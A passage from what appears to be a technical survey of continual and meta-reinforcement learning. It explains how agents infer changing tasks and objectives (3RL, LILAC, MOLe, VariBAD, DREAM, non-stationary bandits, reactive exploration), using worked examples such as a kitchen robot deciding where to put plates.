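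y = r + γ E[Q(s', a', z') − α log π(a'|s', z')],

where γ discounts later rewards. The actor learns to choose actions for which Q − α log π is high. The term with α rewards the actor for staying somewhat random, so the agent keeps trying different actions. However, this randomness isn't aimed at telling tasks apart.

The third part is replay. Each stored trajectory includes its rewards, so the recurrent network can infer which task it came from. This prevents the contradiction that arises when a network trains on individual experiences in shuffled order. If replay gave every task an equal share, only 5% of the training data would come from the current task when the agent reached its twentieth task. In some experiments, Caccia and colleagues therefore capped replay at 80% of the training data.

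3RL's networks never receive a task label, but they do receive a reward after every action, including at test time, and the world resets between episodes. The replay system also keeps old and current data in separate buffers, which requires knowing when a new task begins.

### Finding the top of a hidden hill

Caccia and colleagues first tested 3RL on an artificial problem in which the agent moves around a space and tries to reach the highest point of a hill it can't see. Its position s changes by the action it takes, and its reward is the height at that position:

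r(s, τ) = sᵀA_τ s + b_τ s + c_τ.

Each task τ has its own A, b and c, chosen so that every task has a single peak and all the peaks have the same height. The agent can occupy the same positions in every task, so it can't identify the task from its position, but it usually can from the reward.

The study varied the number of dimensions from 2 to 32, the number of tasks from 2 to 256 and the total training time from 2,000 steps to about a million. It compared 3RL with replay agents that had a task label, no context, or a transformer in place of the recurrent network, across 82,160 runs with randomly chosen settings.

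Among the middle half of runs by score, 3RL ranked above the labelled agent and the one without context when training was short, and its ranking improved as the number of dimensions grew. The transformer did no better than the recurrent network. Caccia and colleagues standardised the scores within each combination of conditions, so these results show how the methods rank but not how well they solved the problem. Among the best 10% of runs, no method had a clear advantage, and the choice of settings mattered more than the choice of method. 3RL's main benefit here was working under a wider range of settings.

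Caccia and colleagues suggest that 3RL, an agent without the task label, could beat an agent with it because the labelled agent tends to memorise a separate solution for each task, while 3RL learns a general method of adapting. On a hill, for example, an agent can learn to use recent changes in height to decide where to go next, and this works on hills it has never seen.

Recognising a known hill is much easier than mapping a new one. In 32 dimensions, a hill's formula has 561 coefficients, and the study's longest history, 16 steps, is too short to determine them all. But if the agent already knows the possible hills and their coefficients are random, a single exact reward will almost always distinguish between them. The experiment gives the agent such a reward at every step, wherever it goes.

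### Robot manipulation

The other tests used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as pushing objects and opening doors. One benchmark, CW10, has ten of these tasks, with a million steps each. Caccia and colleagues created another, MW20, which has twenty tasks with 500,000 steps each. The agent observes the positions of its gripper, the objects and the target. These positions vary randomly, so the agent usually needs several observations to identify the task.

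3RL had a higher average success rate than the other continual learners on both benchmarks, even the learners that received task labels. But the continual learners learned only four of the ten tasks in CW10. Training a separate network for each task still gave the best overall performance, although 3RL learned some of the later tasks faster than the separate networks.

On MW20, 3RL matched a version of itself that trained on all twenty tasks at once. None of the other continual learners matched their own multi-task versions. This is good evidence that 3RL lost little by learning the tasks in sequence, but weaker evidence that it is a good robot controller, because learning many tasks in one network was difficult even when the tasks were trained together. In a separate check on ten tasks, a multi-task agent with a separate output for each task reached only 58% success after 20 million steps.

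Caccia and colleagues think that the recurrent network helped by reducing *gradient conflict*, which occurs when different examples push the same weights in different directions. Better learning of individual tasks doesn't explain the benefit, since adding the network to agents that learned one task at a time lowered their performance by 8.2% on average. The network also didn't keep the weights more stable.

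They measured this conflict by how much the gradients vary within a batch. Earlier work used the angle between two tasks' gradients, which can be misleading. For example, gradients of 0.01 and −0.01 point in opposite directions, even though both call for almost no change to the weight. The angle also misses the conflict between gradients of 0.01 and 0.5, which point the same way even though any single step will be too large for one task or too small for the other.

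In the robot experiments, success correlated negatively with gradient conflict (−0.75) and with instability in the agents' value estimates (−0.81). The explanation is plausible, because context lets a network respond differently to situations that otherwise look the same. For example, a robot holding a door handle should pull in one task and push in another. But a correlation can't show that less conflict caused the success, since networks that have learned their tasks well may have smaller errors and therefore gradients that vary less.

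Caccia and colleagues acknowledge that telling the Meta-World tasks apart may be fairly easy. The tasks' rewards share components for reaching, grasping and pushing, so an arm that starts moving towards an object soon receives useful feedback.

### Choosing a stored policy by its reward

An agent with a separate policy for each task can infer the current task by trying a policy and seeing how much reward it earns. OWL, which Samuel Kessler and colleagues introduced in 2021, has a separate output head for each task. Caccia and colleagues describe OWL as treating the choice of policy as a *multi-armed bandit* problem. The name comes from a gambler who wants to find the best of several slot machines without spending too much on the others.

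At test time OWL gets no task label, and the bandit uses the reward to find the best head. During training, the system still needs some way to know which task the data came from, because it trains a separate head for each task.

The search takes longer as the number of tasks grows. Suppose there are ten heads, only one works, and a single trial is enough to tell whether a head works. An agent that tries them in random order will need 5.5 trials on average.

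A simple bandit also wastes evidence, because it updates only its estimate for the head it used. In card sorting, the colour and number rules give the same answer for the card with one red star, so if the colour head's answer is marked wrong, the number rule must be wrong too. A sorter who tracks the probability of every rule can exclude both at once, but a bandit with a head for each rule would still have to try the number head.

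### Predicting the next task

An agent that waits for evidence of a change will act on the old task for a while after each one. If the changes follow a pattern, it can avoid this by predicting the next task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* (Xie, Harrison and Finn, 2020) introduces LILAC, an extension of soft actor-critic that makes such predictions.

LILAC represents the task in episode i by a hidden vector z^i, which determines the rewards and the way the world responds. The vector can change after every episode but stays fixed within one. Unlike the hidden-mode MDP, which has a fixed set of modes, this model allows z to vary continuously. LILAC works as follows:

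1. Before episode i, a recurrent network predicts z^i from the vectors inferred for earlier episodes.
2. The agent acts for the whole episode using this prediction.
3. After the episode, an inference network estimates z^i from the trajectory τ^i, which contains the states, actions and rewards.
4. LILAC trains on stored episodes, using the vectors inferred from their complete trajectories.

The networks learn z by maximising, for each episode,

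E_q[Σ_t log p(s_t+1, r_t | s_t, a_t; z^i)] − KL(q(z^i|τ^i) ‖ p(z^i|z^(i−1))).

The first term is high when z^i explains what happened in the episode. The second term penalises inferred vectors that differ from the prediction based on the previous one, which encourages the network to find a regular pattern of change.

In one test of LILAC, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target that it couldn't observe. The target moved 0.5 radians around a circle after each episode. An arm that returned to the last target would miss the new one by about half the circle's radius. LILAC could instead learn the pattern and aim for the next position.

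Xie and colleagues also tested a running robot with changing winds and target speeds, a four-legged robot with a changing load, and an agent collecting food in an open world with unknown disturbances. In all four environments, LILAC earned more reward than ordinary soft actor-critic, which settled on an average behaviour. It also did better than SLAC, which estimates the task from the first few steps of each episode. With the arm, LILAC did about equally well whether the target moved 0.2 or 0.8 radians at a time.

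Xie and colleagues did not give LILAC the target or the wind, but it had access to the end of each episode, the only time the task could change. The world did not always reset at those times, since the open world ran continuously while its disturbances followed an episodic schedule.

The reward also provided a lot of evidence. In the reaching task, the reward at each step was the negative of the arm's distance to the target. Four exact distances, measured from points that don't all lie in one plane, are enough to locate a target in three dimensions, and each episode had 150 steps. The arm could therefore work out where the target had been even if it had started in the wrong direction.

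LILAC never revises its prediction during an episode, so if the target moved unpredictably, LILAC couldn't correct the prediction until the next episode. Xie and colleagues suggest updating z as evidence arrives.

### A growing set of dynamics models

Nagabandi, Finn and Levine (2018), in *Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning*, had already built an agent that could respond to changes at any time. Their method, MOLe, is model-based, meaning it learns to predict the next state and then plans actions that should lead to high reward. It keeps several prediction models and adds new ones as needed.

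At each step, MOLe calculates how likely it is that model i explains the last K transitions:

P(i | x_t, y_t) ∝ p_i(y_t | x_t) · n_i.

Here x_t contains the recent states and actions, y_t contains the states that followed, and n_i is the amount of past experience that MOLe has assigned to model i. A new model gets a constant α in place of n_i. If the new model is the most probable, MOLe keeps it. Every model then takes a training step scaled by its probability, so models that don't fit the current data hardly change. New models start from weights trained earlier to adapt quickly.

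Like the expert weights in CN-DPM, n_i is counted over the whole past, but MOLe also uses temporal correlation by evaluating several transitions together. Suppose one model accounts for 90% of past experience and another for 10%, but each of the last ten transitions is twice as likely under the second. Together, those transitions are 1,024 times as likely under the second model, which outweighs the first model's 9 to 1 advantage from the count.

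In one test, a simulated running robot's motors changed every 500 steps. MOLe detected the changes, created models for them and reused the old models when the old conditions returned. In another test, a six-legged robot walked straight, turned and sometimes had a crippled leg. Nagabandi and colleagues compared MOLe with a single model that kept training on recent data. During the first 500 steps of normal walking, the two performed within 10% of each other. By the last 500 steps of normal walking, the single model's performance was 200% lower because it had adapted to other conditions in the meantime.

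MOLe didn't always create a new model for what a person would call a separate task. When the running robot crossed slopes of different steepness, MOLe used one model throughout. This did no harm, because the prepared weights could adapt quickly from one slope to another.

MOLe received no task labels or boundary signals during these tests, but it had already trained on related problems, such as robots with one faulty motor. The changes were also easy to detect, because a robot with a crippled leg gets evidence of the problem whenever it tries to use that leg, and it needs to use its legs to earn reward.

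MOLe infers how the world responds to actions, but not what counts as success. As with a model that predicts only video, a change in the objective alone would not affect its predictions, and so would not cause it to switch.

### Adjusting to a new objective without identifying it

Another approach is to respond to changes in reward without working out which task is in force. Anand and Precup (2023), in *Prediction and Control in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that keeping a separate policy or value estimate for each task limits the number of tasks an agent can handle, and that recognising the current task may be difficult. Their method instead divides the estimated value of each action into two parts:

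Q(s, a) = Q_P(s, a) + Q_T(s, a).

Q_P is the permanent part, which learns slowly from all tasks. Q_T is the transient part, which quickly corrects it for the current situation. After each step, the agent calculates its prediction error

δ = r + γ max_a' Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)

and changes only the transient part to reduce it. Every k steps, it moves the permanent part a little towards the combined value and then multiplies the transient part by λ, a number between 0 and 1, so that old corrections fade.

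In a simplified version of the problem, Anand and Precup prove that the permanent part converges to the average value across tasks. This average is the best starting point if the next task is drawn independently and the aim is to minimise expected squared error, but it can contain little information about the current objective. If a red item is worth +1 in half the tasks and −1 in the other half, its average value is 0, and the transient part has to learn its current value after every change.

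They tested PT-DQN, a neural-network version, in Jelly Bean World, an endless grid containing red, green and blue items. The agent saw a small area around itself and received rewards for collecting items. The value of each colour changed every 150,000 steps during a run of 2.1 million steps. PT-DQN received no labels, boundary signals or resets.

It earned more reward than DQN, the standard method it builds on, with roughly the same number of parameters. It also beat a version of DQN that was given the current task and had a separate output head for each task. Anand and Precup think this version did poorly because the heads shared a network that kept changing, so heads became outdated when they weren't in use.

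A larger replay buffer made DQN perform worse because the old rewards no longer applied. Replay helped 3RL because its recurrent network could use the rewards in each trajectory to distinguish old tasks from the current one. DQN had no such context, so an old reward for a red item contradicted the new one.

The choice of k and λ could reveal the task schedule to the agent. With λ at 0 and k equal to the time between changes, the agent would reset its corrections exactly when the task changed. However, in a small grid world with hidden changes, every value of k that Anand and Precup tried beat ordinary Q-learning with at least one value of λ. Performance dropped only slightly when the permanent part updated much more or less often than the task changed. The method still benefits from tuning, and Meinert and colleagues point out that tuning over complete lifetimes can give an agent information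 it couldn't get if it had only one life.

In November 2026, Anand and Precup published a successor, *Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, which keeps a neural network for the permanent part but stores the transient part in tables. The method divides each observation into small pieces, such as the object at each position, and uses them to assign similar observations to the same section of a table. A correction mainly changes the entry for the current observation and changes neighbouring entries less. The agent can therefore learn a new value quickly without disturbing its estimates for unrelated situations.

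In one of their tests, the input contains no clue to the objective. Each of five states appears as a random photograph from one CIFAR-10 category, and the agent chooses among five actions. The best action switches among three possibilities every 100,000 steps with no signal, while the photographs come from the same categories throughout. If the three are equally common, a fixed policy based only on the photograph can be right at most a third of the time.

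The new method adapted quickly after each switch. PQN, a strong recent method, recovered slowly, and adding elastic weight consolidation didn't help. An all-network version of the permanent and transient method failed to learn a useful policy. In a separate test with one switch, the new method adapted faster than three competitors that were told when the task changed.

It also learned faster than PQN on Craftax-Classic, a survival game with 22 achievements. It reached a score of 15 within 150 million steps, while PQN needed more than 200 million. The game's rewards don't change, so this result doesn't show whether the agent can adapt to a new objective.

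Neither version can recognise an old objective, so when an old reward scheme returns, the agent has to correct its values again through experience. It can do this quickly if it receives a reward at almost every step, as in the photograph test.

### Environments without resets

Resets make it safer for an agent to be wrong about its task. If an agent falls into a pit, a reset limits the loss to the rest of the episode, but without one the agent might be stuck there for all its remaining time.

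*Reset-Free Lifelong Learning with Skill-Space Planning* (2020) tests agents in changing environments with such *sink states*. Its method, LiSP, learns a set of skills using rewards it generates itself. It then uses a model of the world to plan sequences of these skills, which should let it plan further ahead than if it chose one action at a time. The paper compares LiSP with PETS, which plans individual actions, and with soft actor-critic.

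An agent that learns from rewards it generates itself can practise skills before it knows what they will be for. A robot could learn to open cupboards and carry plates without being told where the plates belong. But it would still need information about the current objective to choose between those skills.

*Modular Continual Learning in a Unified Visual Environment* (Feigelis, Sheffer and Yamins, 2017) describes TouchStream, an earlier environment for visual tasks, modeled on a touchscreen. At each step the agent receives an image and a reward, then touches a point on the screen. It never receives a signal to reset to an initial state.

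The same image can require different touches in different tasks. For example, a photograph of a dog might require a touch on the left half of the screen in one task and on a corner of the box around the dog in another. The agent has to discover from reward which touch the current task requires.

Its task modules predict the reward for touching each point on the screen. As in card sorting, the agent gets feedback only on the action it chose, so training corrects only the prediction for the point it touched. The modules receive the current image, the previous image and the previous touch, but not the previous reward. When the objective changes, the agent therefore has to retrain a module or switch to another to respond differently to the same inputs.

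A controller combines the modules. Feigelis and colleagues report that it lets new modules learn much faster by reusing what earlier ones learned. The agent explores by sampling touches from its map of predicted rewards, so it tries promising areas more often. This searches a large screen efficiently, but it doesn't favour touches that would distinguish one objective from another.

### What a recurrent policy remembers

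The evidence suggests that the hidden state of an agent such as 3RL contains more information about what to do than a task label or a belief about the task would.

Caccia and colleagues plotted 3RL's hidden states during several robot tasks. As training progressed, the states at the start of an episode moved closer together, which makes sense because the agent has no evidence about the task at that point. The states kept changing throughout the episode, and the paths for different tasks sometimes crossed. If the network had only been identifying the task, the states should have separated and then stayed apart.

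Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, studied this in more detail by training agents to solve mazes and video games. In the mazes, an agent could see only the three-by-three area around itself. It attempted the same maze several times. Its position was reset after each attempt but its memory was not, so it could explore at first and later use what it had learned.

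Once an agent had found a good route, its hidden state settled into a *limit cycle*, a loop it repeated on every attempt. When Li and colleagues disturbed the hidden state or moved the agent, the state soon returned to the loop. They found these loops in three kinds of recurrent network and with two very different training methods, but not in untrained networks.

Similar routes also had similar loops, and a loop's position indicated the length and direction of its route. The correlation between routes and loops stayed above 0.7 across the ten strongest shared patterns. In a random network forced to take the same actions as the agent, the correlation fell sharply after the first three patterns.

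To test whether the agent used this information, Li and colleagues inserted the hidden state for the best route into an agent that had not yet explored the maze. They kept only the parts most closely related to behaviour and randomised the rest. The agent skipped exploration and typically settled on the best route after about 50 steps instead of 250. When they randomised only the behaviour-related parts and kept the rest, the advantage disappeared.

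This is strong evidence that the hidden state stores a usable solution, but it doesn't show that the agent keeps a belief about which mazes remain possible. An agent could find and remember a good route without representing the alternatives it had ruled out.

The stability of these loops might also be a disadvantage if the task changed. A memory that quickly recovers from disturbances filters out irrelevant noise, but it might also filter out the first signs of a new objective. Li and colleagues kept the task fixed throughout each series of attempts, so they did not test this. They also leave for future work how rewards guide the hidden state to the right loop, which is the stage when the agent infers the task.

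### When ordinary behaviour reveals too little

In most of these experiments, the agent could infer the task from evidence it got as a by-product of pursuing reward. The hidden hill gave a reward at every position, the robot arm could use the distance to the target to infer the target's location, and a crippled leg affected the next step.

The robot arm would lose this evidence if it received a reward only when it touched the target. If it went to the wrong place, it would learn that the target wasn't there, but not how far away it was or in which direction. It might need many attempts to locate a target that it could have found from four distances.

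An agent may also have a reason to avoid the actions that would help it infer the task. Suppose the kitchen robot thinks the plates are equally likely to belong in the left or the right cupboard. It earns 1 for using the correct cupboard, 0 for using the wrong one, and 0.6 for leaving a plate on the worktop. Either cupboard has an expected reward of 0.5, so a robot that considers only the next plate chooses the worktop. But the reward for using the worktop is the same whichever cupboard is correct, so the robot's belief doesn't change and it makes the same choice next time.

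Over ten plates, this robot earns a total reward of 6. If it instead tried one cupboard with the first plate, the result would show where the other nine belonged, and it would earn 9.5 on average. An agent that only chooses the action with the highest expected reward for the current plate would never learn where the plates belong. A policy with some randomness, like 3RL's, might eventually try a cupboard by accident, and training on the total reward from many such kitchens could teach an agent to do so deliberately.

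## Acting in order to find out the objective

Whether the kitchen robot should try a cupboard depends on how many plates are left. If n plates remain, a robot that starts with a cupboard earns n − 0.5 on average, because it has to guess only for the first plate. Using the worktop for all of them earns 0.6n on average. The worktop is therefore better with one plate left, but with two, trying a cupboard earns 1.5 on average and the worktop 1.2.

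Trying a cupboard lowers the reward for the first plate by 0.1 and raises it by 0.4 for every later one. If the plates never run out, but each reward counts only γ times as much as the one before, trying a cupboard is worthwhile whenever γ is above 0.2.

### Making the belief part of the state

The *Bayes-adaptive* Markov decision process generalises this calculation by adding the agent's belief b to the state s. A robot that knows where the plates go is then in a different state from one that doesn't, even if the kitchen looks the same. An action can therefore be valuable for how it changes the belief as well as for how it changes the world.

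*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) expresses the best achievable value as a Bellman equation, which splits the value of a state into the next reward and the value of what follows. If the rewards are uncertain too, the equation becomes

V(s, b) = max_a Σ p(r, s' | s, a, b) [r + γ V(s', b')].

The sum runs over possible rewards r and next states s'. Their probabilities are averages over the contexts that the agent considers possible, and b' is the belief after the Bayesian update. For the kitchen robot, let b be the probability that the left cupboard is correct. With n plates left and no discounting,

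V_n(b) = max{0.6 + V_n−1(b), max(b, 1 − b) + n − 1}.

The equation contains no separate bonus for curiosity, so information is valuable only if it leads to better actions later. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) points out that the best policy reduces uncertainty only when this helps it collect more reward in the time left.

The best policy also depends on the initial belief, as *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) makes explicit. If the robot starts certain that the plates belong in one of the two cupboards, it will never infer that they belong in the dishwasher.

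Most interesting problems can't be solved exactly. Zintgraf and colleagues give three reasons: designers usually don't know what form the rewards and dynamics take, computing the exact belief often takes too much computation, and planning over beliefs takes too much even when the belief is correct. For example, if a goal could be in any of 20 places, an agent might have ruled out any of about a million combinations of places. If it has five possible actions, there are about 30 billion ways to choose the next 15. *VariBASed* (2026), which combines learned beliefs with planning, still has to approximate both the belief and the policy.

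### Learning to explore by practising on many tasks

*Meta-reinforcement learning* avoids solving the equation by training an agent on many related tasks. In each training trial, the agent attempts a randomly drawn task for one or more episodes. It learns a way of exploring that works across the family of tasks.

RL-squared (RL²), which two groups introduced in 2016, does this with a recurrent network. The network receives its previous action and reward at each step, and training maximises the total reward over the trial. If trying a cupboard early leads to more reward later, training makes the network more likely to do so. The weights stay fixed in a new task, so any learning happens in the network's memory.

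VariBAD gives the agent an explicit belief. It has three parts:

1. An encoder reads the history and produces a probability distribution over a short vector m, which represents the task.
2. A decoder uses m to predict the states and rewards of the whole trial, including those still to come.
3. A policy chooses actions from the current state and the distribution over m, so it can behave differently when it is uncertain.

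At each time t, the encoder and decoder learn by maximising

E_q[log p(τ|m)] − KL(q(m|τ_:t) ‖ q(m|τ_:t−1)),

where τ is the whole trial and τ_:t is the part up to time t. The first term rewards good predictions, and the second discourages needless changes of belief. Because the decoder has to predict the future as well as the past, the encoder learns to infer what the agent would find in places it has not yet visited.

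Zintgraf and colleagues tested VariBAD on a five-by-five grid with a hidden goal. The agent lost 0.1 for each step it spent off the goal and earned 1 for each step on it. Each attempt lasted 15 steps, after which the agent returned to the start and the goal stayed in place. VariBAD searched the grid systematically, and its predicted chance of reward dropped to zero for each empty cell it visited. From the third attempt on, it did as well as an agent that knew where the goal was. An exact Bayes-optimal agent reached that level on the second attempt.

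### Acting on a guess

*Posterior sampling* is a cheaper way to explore. The agent draws one hypothesis from its belief, acts for an episode as if that hypothesis were true, and then updates the belief. Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, built this into a method called PEARL. Its encoder calculates the belief about the task vector z by multiplying together one factor for each past experience:

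q(z | c_1, …, c_N) ∝ Π_n Ψ(z|c_n).

Here c_n is one step of experience, made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. PEARL keeps the same guess for a whole episode. This helps when rewards are sparse, because the agent goes all the way to a possible goal instead of wandering at random.

Posterior sampling would make the kitchen robot try a cupboard at once, since the worktop is not the best choice under either hypothesis. But the robot would also put its last plate in a cupboard, even though the worktop gives a higher reward on average, because posterior sampling does not account for how much time is left.

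A robot that always acts as if its guess were true also ignores actions whose only benefit is information. Suppose there are ten cupboards and a note on the fridge that names the correct one. Reading the note takes as long as putting away one plate and earns no reward. Trying the cupboards in random order puts an average of 4.5 plates in the wrong cupboards, so reading the note is better if there are plenty of plates. But the robot never reads it, because a robot that already knew the right cupboard would have no reason to.

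In the grid test, posterior sampling needed about six attempts to match the agent that knew the goal. Zintgraf and colleagues also compared methods on four simulated walking and running tasks. Only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode, while PEARL began to do well in the third. But Rakelly and colleagues report that PEARL needed 20 to 100 times less experience during training than earlier methods.

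### Learning to explore before knowing how to use the results

RL² and VariBAD could in principle learn to read the note, but they may never do so in training. At first the robot doesn't know how to use the note, so reading it only wastes time, and training discourages it. If the robot stops reading the note, it never learns to use it. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*.

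In a task where only one of eight exploratory actions reveals anything useful, an agent that picks an action at random 10% of the time will take the useful one by chance only about once in 80 episodes. Its estimate of that action's value also stays low because it hasn't learned to use the result.

Their method, DREAM, trains exploration separately:

1. Each training task has an ID. An encoder turns the ID into a code z, and a policy learns to earn reward with z as an input. It doesn't have to explore, because z already tells it about the task.
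2. A penalty on the information in z removes details that the policy doesn't need, such as the colour of the walls.
3. A second policy learns to explore. A decoder tries to infer z from this policy's experience, and the policy earns a reward when the decoder's estimate improves.
4. In a new task, the second policy explores for one episode, the decoder estimates z, and the first policy uses that estimate to earn reward.

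The exploration reward for each step is

log q(z|τ_:t+1) − log q(z|τ_:t) − c,

where q is the decoder's probability and c is a small cost for taking time. If z identifies the correct cupboard, reading the note raises its probability from 1/10 to 1 and earns ln 10, or about 2.3, before subtracting c. Trying one wrong cupboard raises it only to 1/9 and earns about 0.1. Reading the note therefore earns a reward even before the robot has learned to put plates away.

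Liu and colleagues prove that optimising these separate objectives also maximises reward in the task if the networks are flexible enough and the exploration episode is long enough. They also prove that, in a simple setting, DREAM needs fewer training samples than RL², by a factor that grows exponentially with episode length.

### Buses, fridges and a sign

Liu and colleagues designed their tests so that useful exploration differed from doing the task. In one grid world, the agent knew its goal but didn't know where four coloured buses went. It could also ride grey buses, which were never useful. DREAM learned to ride the coloured buses during exploration and ignore the grey ones. Without the penalty on unnecessary information, it wasted its exploration on the grey buses.

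In another version, touching a map revealed where all the coloured buses went. DREAM learned to go to the map first, then took the right bus in the next episode. IMPORT and E-RL², two methods that train exploration and task performance together, did no better in either version than an agent that didn't explore. VariBAD eventually reached the same level. Even ideal posterior sampling, with a perfect belief and a perfect policy for each hypothesis, didn't explore optimally.

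In a cooking test, the agent received a recipe but had to find out which ingredient each fridge contained. DREAM checked every fridge before cooking and performed almost optimally, even with an arrangement that had not appeared in training. E-RL² checked the fridges only sometimes, and its returns were 3.8 times lower.

The hardest test used images from a three-dimensional room. The agent knew whether to collect a key or a block, but it had to walk around a barrier and read a sign to learn the colour. The reward was 1 for the right object and −1 for a wrong one. An agent that guesses among three equally likely colours loses 1/3 on average, so an agent that hasn't read the sign does better by collecting nothing. The competing methods learned to collect nothing and earned close to zero, while only DREAM learned to read the sign.

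These results average only three training runs, but the difference is large and has a clear explanation. The sign test is especially relevant to inferring an objective because the sign provides no reward but determines which object will. However, DREAM's score counted only what happened after the exploration episode, whereas an agent in a continuous stream has to explore during time it could spend earning reward.

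### Adapting within the context of a transformer

*In-context reinforcement learning* lets a transformer adapt without changing its weights. Its input, or context, contains past states, actions and rewards, and grows as the agent acts. One common method, algorithm distillation, trains the model on records of other agents learning tasks. The behaviour in each record improves over time, so the model learns to produce similar improvement on a new task.

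This improvement can be unreliable. In *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that algorithm distillation's reward sometimes dropped sharply during testing. They suggest that the total reward from a few episodes is too noisy to show which actions helped.

Their method, CV-ICRL, also predicts how much reward the agent will earn from its current state, given its history. It writes this prediction, v, into the context, where later computations can use it. The next reward plus the predicted value, r_t + γv_t+1, varies less than the sum of all later rewards. Zhang and colleagues prove this for perfect predictions, but their view that the transformer uses the prediction this way is a working interpretation.

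In tests on small grid worlds, with 20 unseen tasks of each type, CV-ICRL had an average return of 0.902 on the harder of two crossing tasks, compared with 0.865 for algorithm distillation, and a measure of instability fell from 15.8% to 13.2%. On the easier task, CV-ICRL's return was 0.945, compared with 0.929. These are modest gains over a method that already did well.

CV-ICRL keeps its context when an episode resets and drops the oldest experience when the context is full. This could help it stop relying on an outdated objective. But its training is designed for one fixed task at a time, so it doesn't particularly encourage learning to check whether the objective has changed.

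### When the objective changes silently

Some changes are easy to notice. Suppose the kitchen robot knows which of two cupboards is correct, but the correct one switches with probability H before each plate. If the robot uses the cupboard that was correct last time, it earns 1 − H per plate on average, and each result shows whether a switch has happened. At H = 0.4 it earns 0.6, which is no better than the worktop, because its knowledge goes out of date too quickly.

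Now suppose there is only one cupboard. Putting plates there gives a reward of 1 if the owner wants them there and 0 otherwise. The robot tries the cupboard, gets 0 and goes back to the worktop. If the owner later changes their mind, the worktop still gives 0.6, so the robot can't detect the change while it keeps using the worktop. If the robot assumes that objectives never change, it will never try the cupboard again.

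A robot that allows for change can deduce, as with delayed feedback, that its knowledge is getting old. If the owner's wishes switch with probability H before each plate, the chance that the cupboard is now correct after k plates is

½(1 − (1 − 2H)^k).

With H at 1%, this reaches about 15% after 17 plates. The robot can use this to decide how often to check. It loses 0.6 on each unsuccessful check, so checking every k plates loses about 0.6/k per plate. Each change also goes unnoticed for about k/2 plates, at a loss of 0.4 per plate, which adds an average loss of about 0.4 × H × k/2 per plate. The total loss is smallest when k is about √(3/H), so the robot should check about every 17 plates if H is 1%, and about every 170 if H is 0.01%.

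### Forced exploration in changing bandits

Similarly, in multi-armed bandit problems where rewards don't change, good algorithms choose the worse options less and less often. The popular upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm tries them a number of times that grows only with the logarithm of time. If it tries a worse option ten times between steps 1,000 and 10,000, it will try that option only about ten more times by step 100,000.

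This is efficient in a fixed world but risky in a changing one. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) proves a trade-off in *regret*, the reward an agent loses by not always choosing the best option. Ignoring constants, a policy with regret R over T steps in a fixed world can have regret of at least T/R if the world changes. Over a million steps, a policy that loses 14 when nothing changes could lose about 70,000 after a change. A policy that balances the two losses would still lose about √T, or 1,000, in each case.

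One remedy is to force the agent to keep trying every option. *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (2018) combines UCB with regular sampling of all the options and a change detector. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, show how to do this with many combinations of bandit algorithm and detector. Their procedure has three steps:

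1. At regular intervals, it tries every option once.
2. The rest of the time, it follows an ordinary bandit algorithm.
3. If the detector finds a change in any option's rewards, it discards all past data and starts again.

They set the share of forced choices to

α_k = α_0 √(kA log T / T),

where A is the number of options, α_0 is a constant, and k starts at 1 and rises by one after each detected change. With five options, 100,000 steps and α_0 = 1, the agent spends about 2.4% of its time on forced exploration at first, and 4.8% after three detected changes.

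Huang and colleagues prove that, if changes are far enough apart, the regret is at most about √(A N T log T), where N is the number of changes. No algorithm can guarantee less than about √(A N T), so this bound is nearly the best possible. Without forced exploration, an algorithm such as UCB could need time proportional to the length of the whole stream to collect enough evidence about a neglected option.

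An agent can sometimes do without forced exploration. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) discusses methods that omit it when all the options change at the same time, or when rewards can only fall. The robot with two cupboards is an example of the first case, because the cupboard it is using stops giving rewards when the other one becomes correct.

The bandit results assume that the agent can try any option at any step. A physical robot may have to cross the building to check an option, and some checks could do damage it can't undo. The procedure also discards everything after an alarm, but a continual learner would do better to check whether an old objective has returned.

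### Exploring after a surprise

An agent can also explore more when something unexpected happens. Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues (2022), in *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, train one model to predict the next observation and another to predict the reward. The agent learns from a combined reward,

r = α r_obs + β r_pred + (1 − α − β) r_env,

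where r_env is the reward from the environment, and r_obs and r_pred are the errors of the two models. After a change the errors rise, which attracts the agent to whatever it can no longer predict. As the models learn the new situation, the bonus shrinks.

They tested this in Jelly Bean World, the endless grid that Anand and Precup also used. Green items were initially worth 1 and red items −1, and these values repeatedly swapped, either suddenly or gradually, without a signal or a reset. Standard PPO, an algorithm that learns only from its latest experience, adapted fairly well, while DQN failed completely. DQN recovered from abrupt changes when the researchers shortened its replay buffer and restarted its exploration at each change, but this required knowing when the changes would happen.

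Adding the exploration bonus to PPO significantly improved its performance after abrupt swaps, whether they came every million steps or every 100,000. It made little difference during gradual swaps, where PPO's performance was already close to the best possible. The bonus also helped a lot when the rewards stayed the same but the colours of the items and background changed, a change that PPO without the bonus failed to recover from.

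The kind of exploration mattered. Simply making PPO more random helped after the colours changed, but not after the rewards changed. In the second case, the agent already knew how to reach the items and only needed to learn which ones to collect, so random movement was of little use.

A PPO agent with a recurrent network learned more slowly, and when changes were frequent or gradual, it often settled on collecting nothing. As with the worktop, the agent is then stuck, because it can't learn what the items are now worth without collecting them.

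Reactive exploration needs no task labels, boundary signals or earlier training on related tasks, so it comes closer to the task-free setting than the meta-learning methods do. But the agent can react to a change only after it experiences something it failed to predict. In Jelly Bean World, an agent that collects green items notices as soon as they become harmful. The robot at the worktop, by contrast, would keep predicting its reward of 0.6 correctly, so prediction errors would never prompt it to return to the cupboard.

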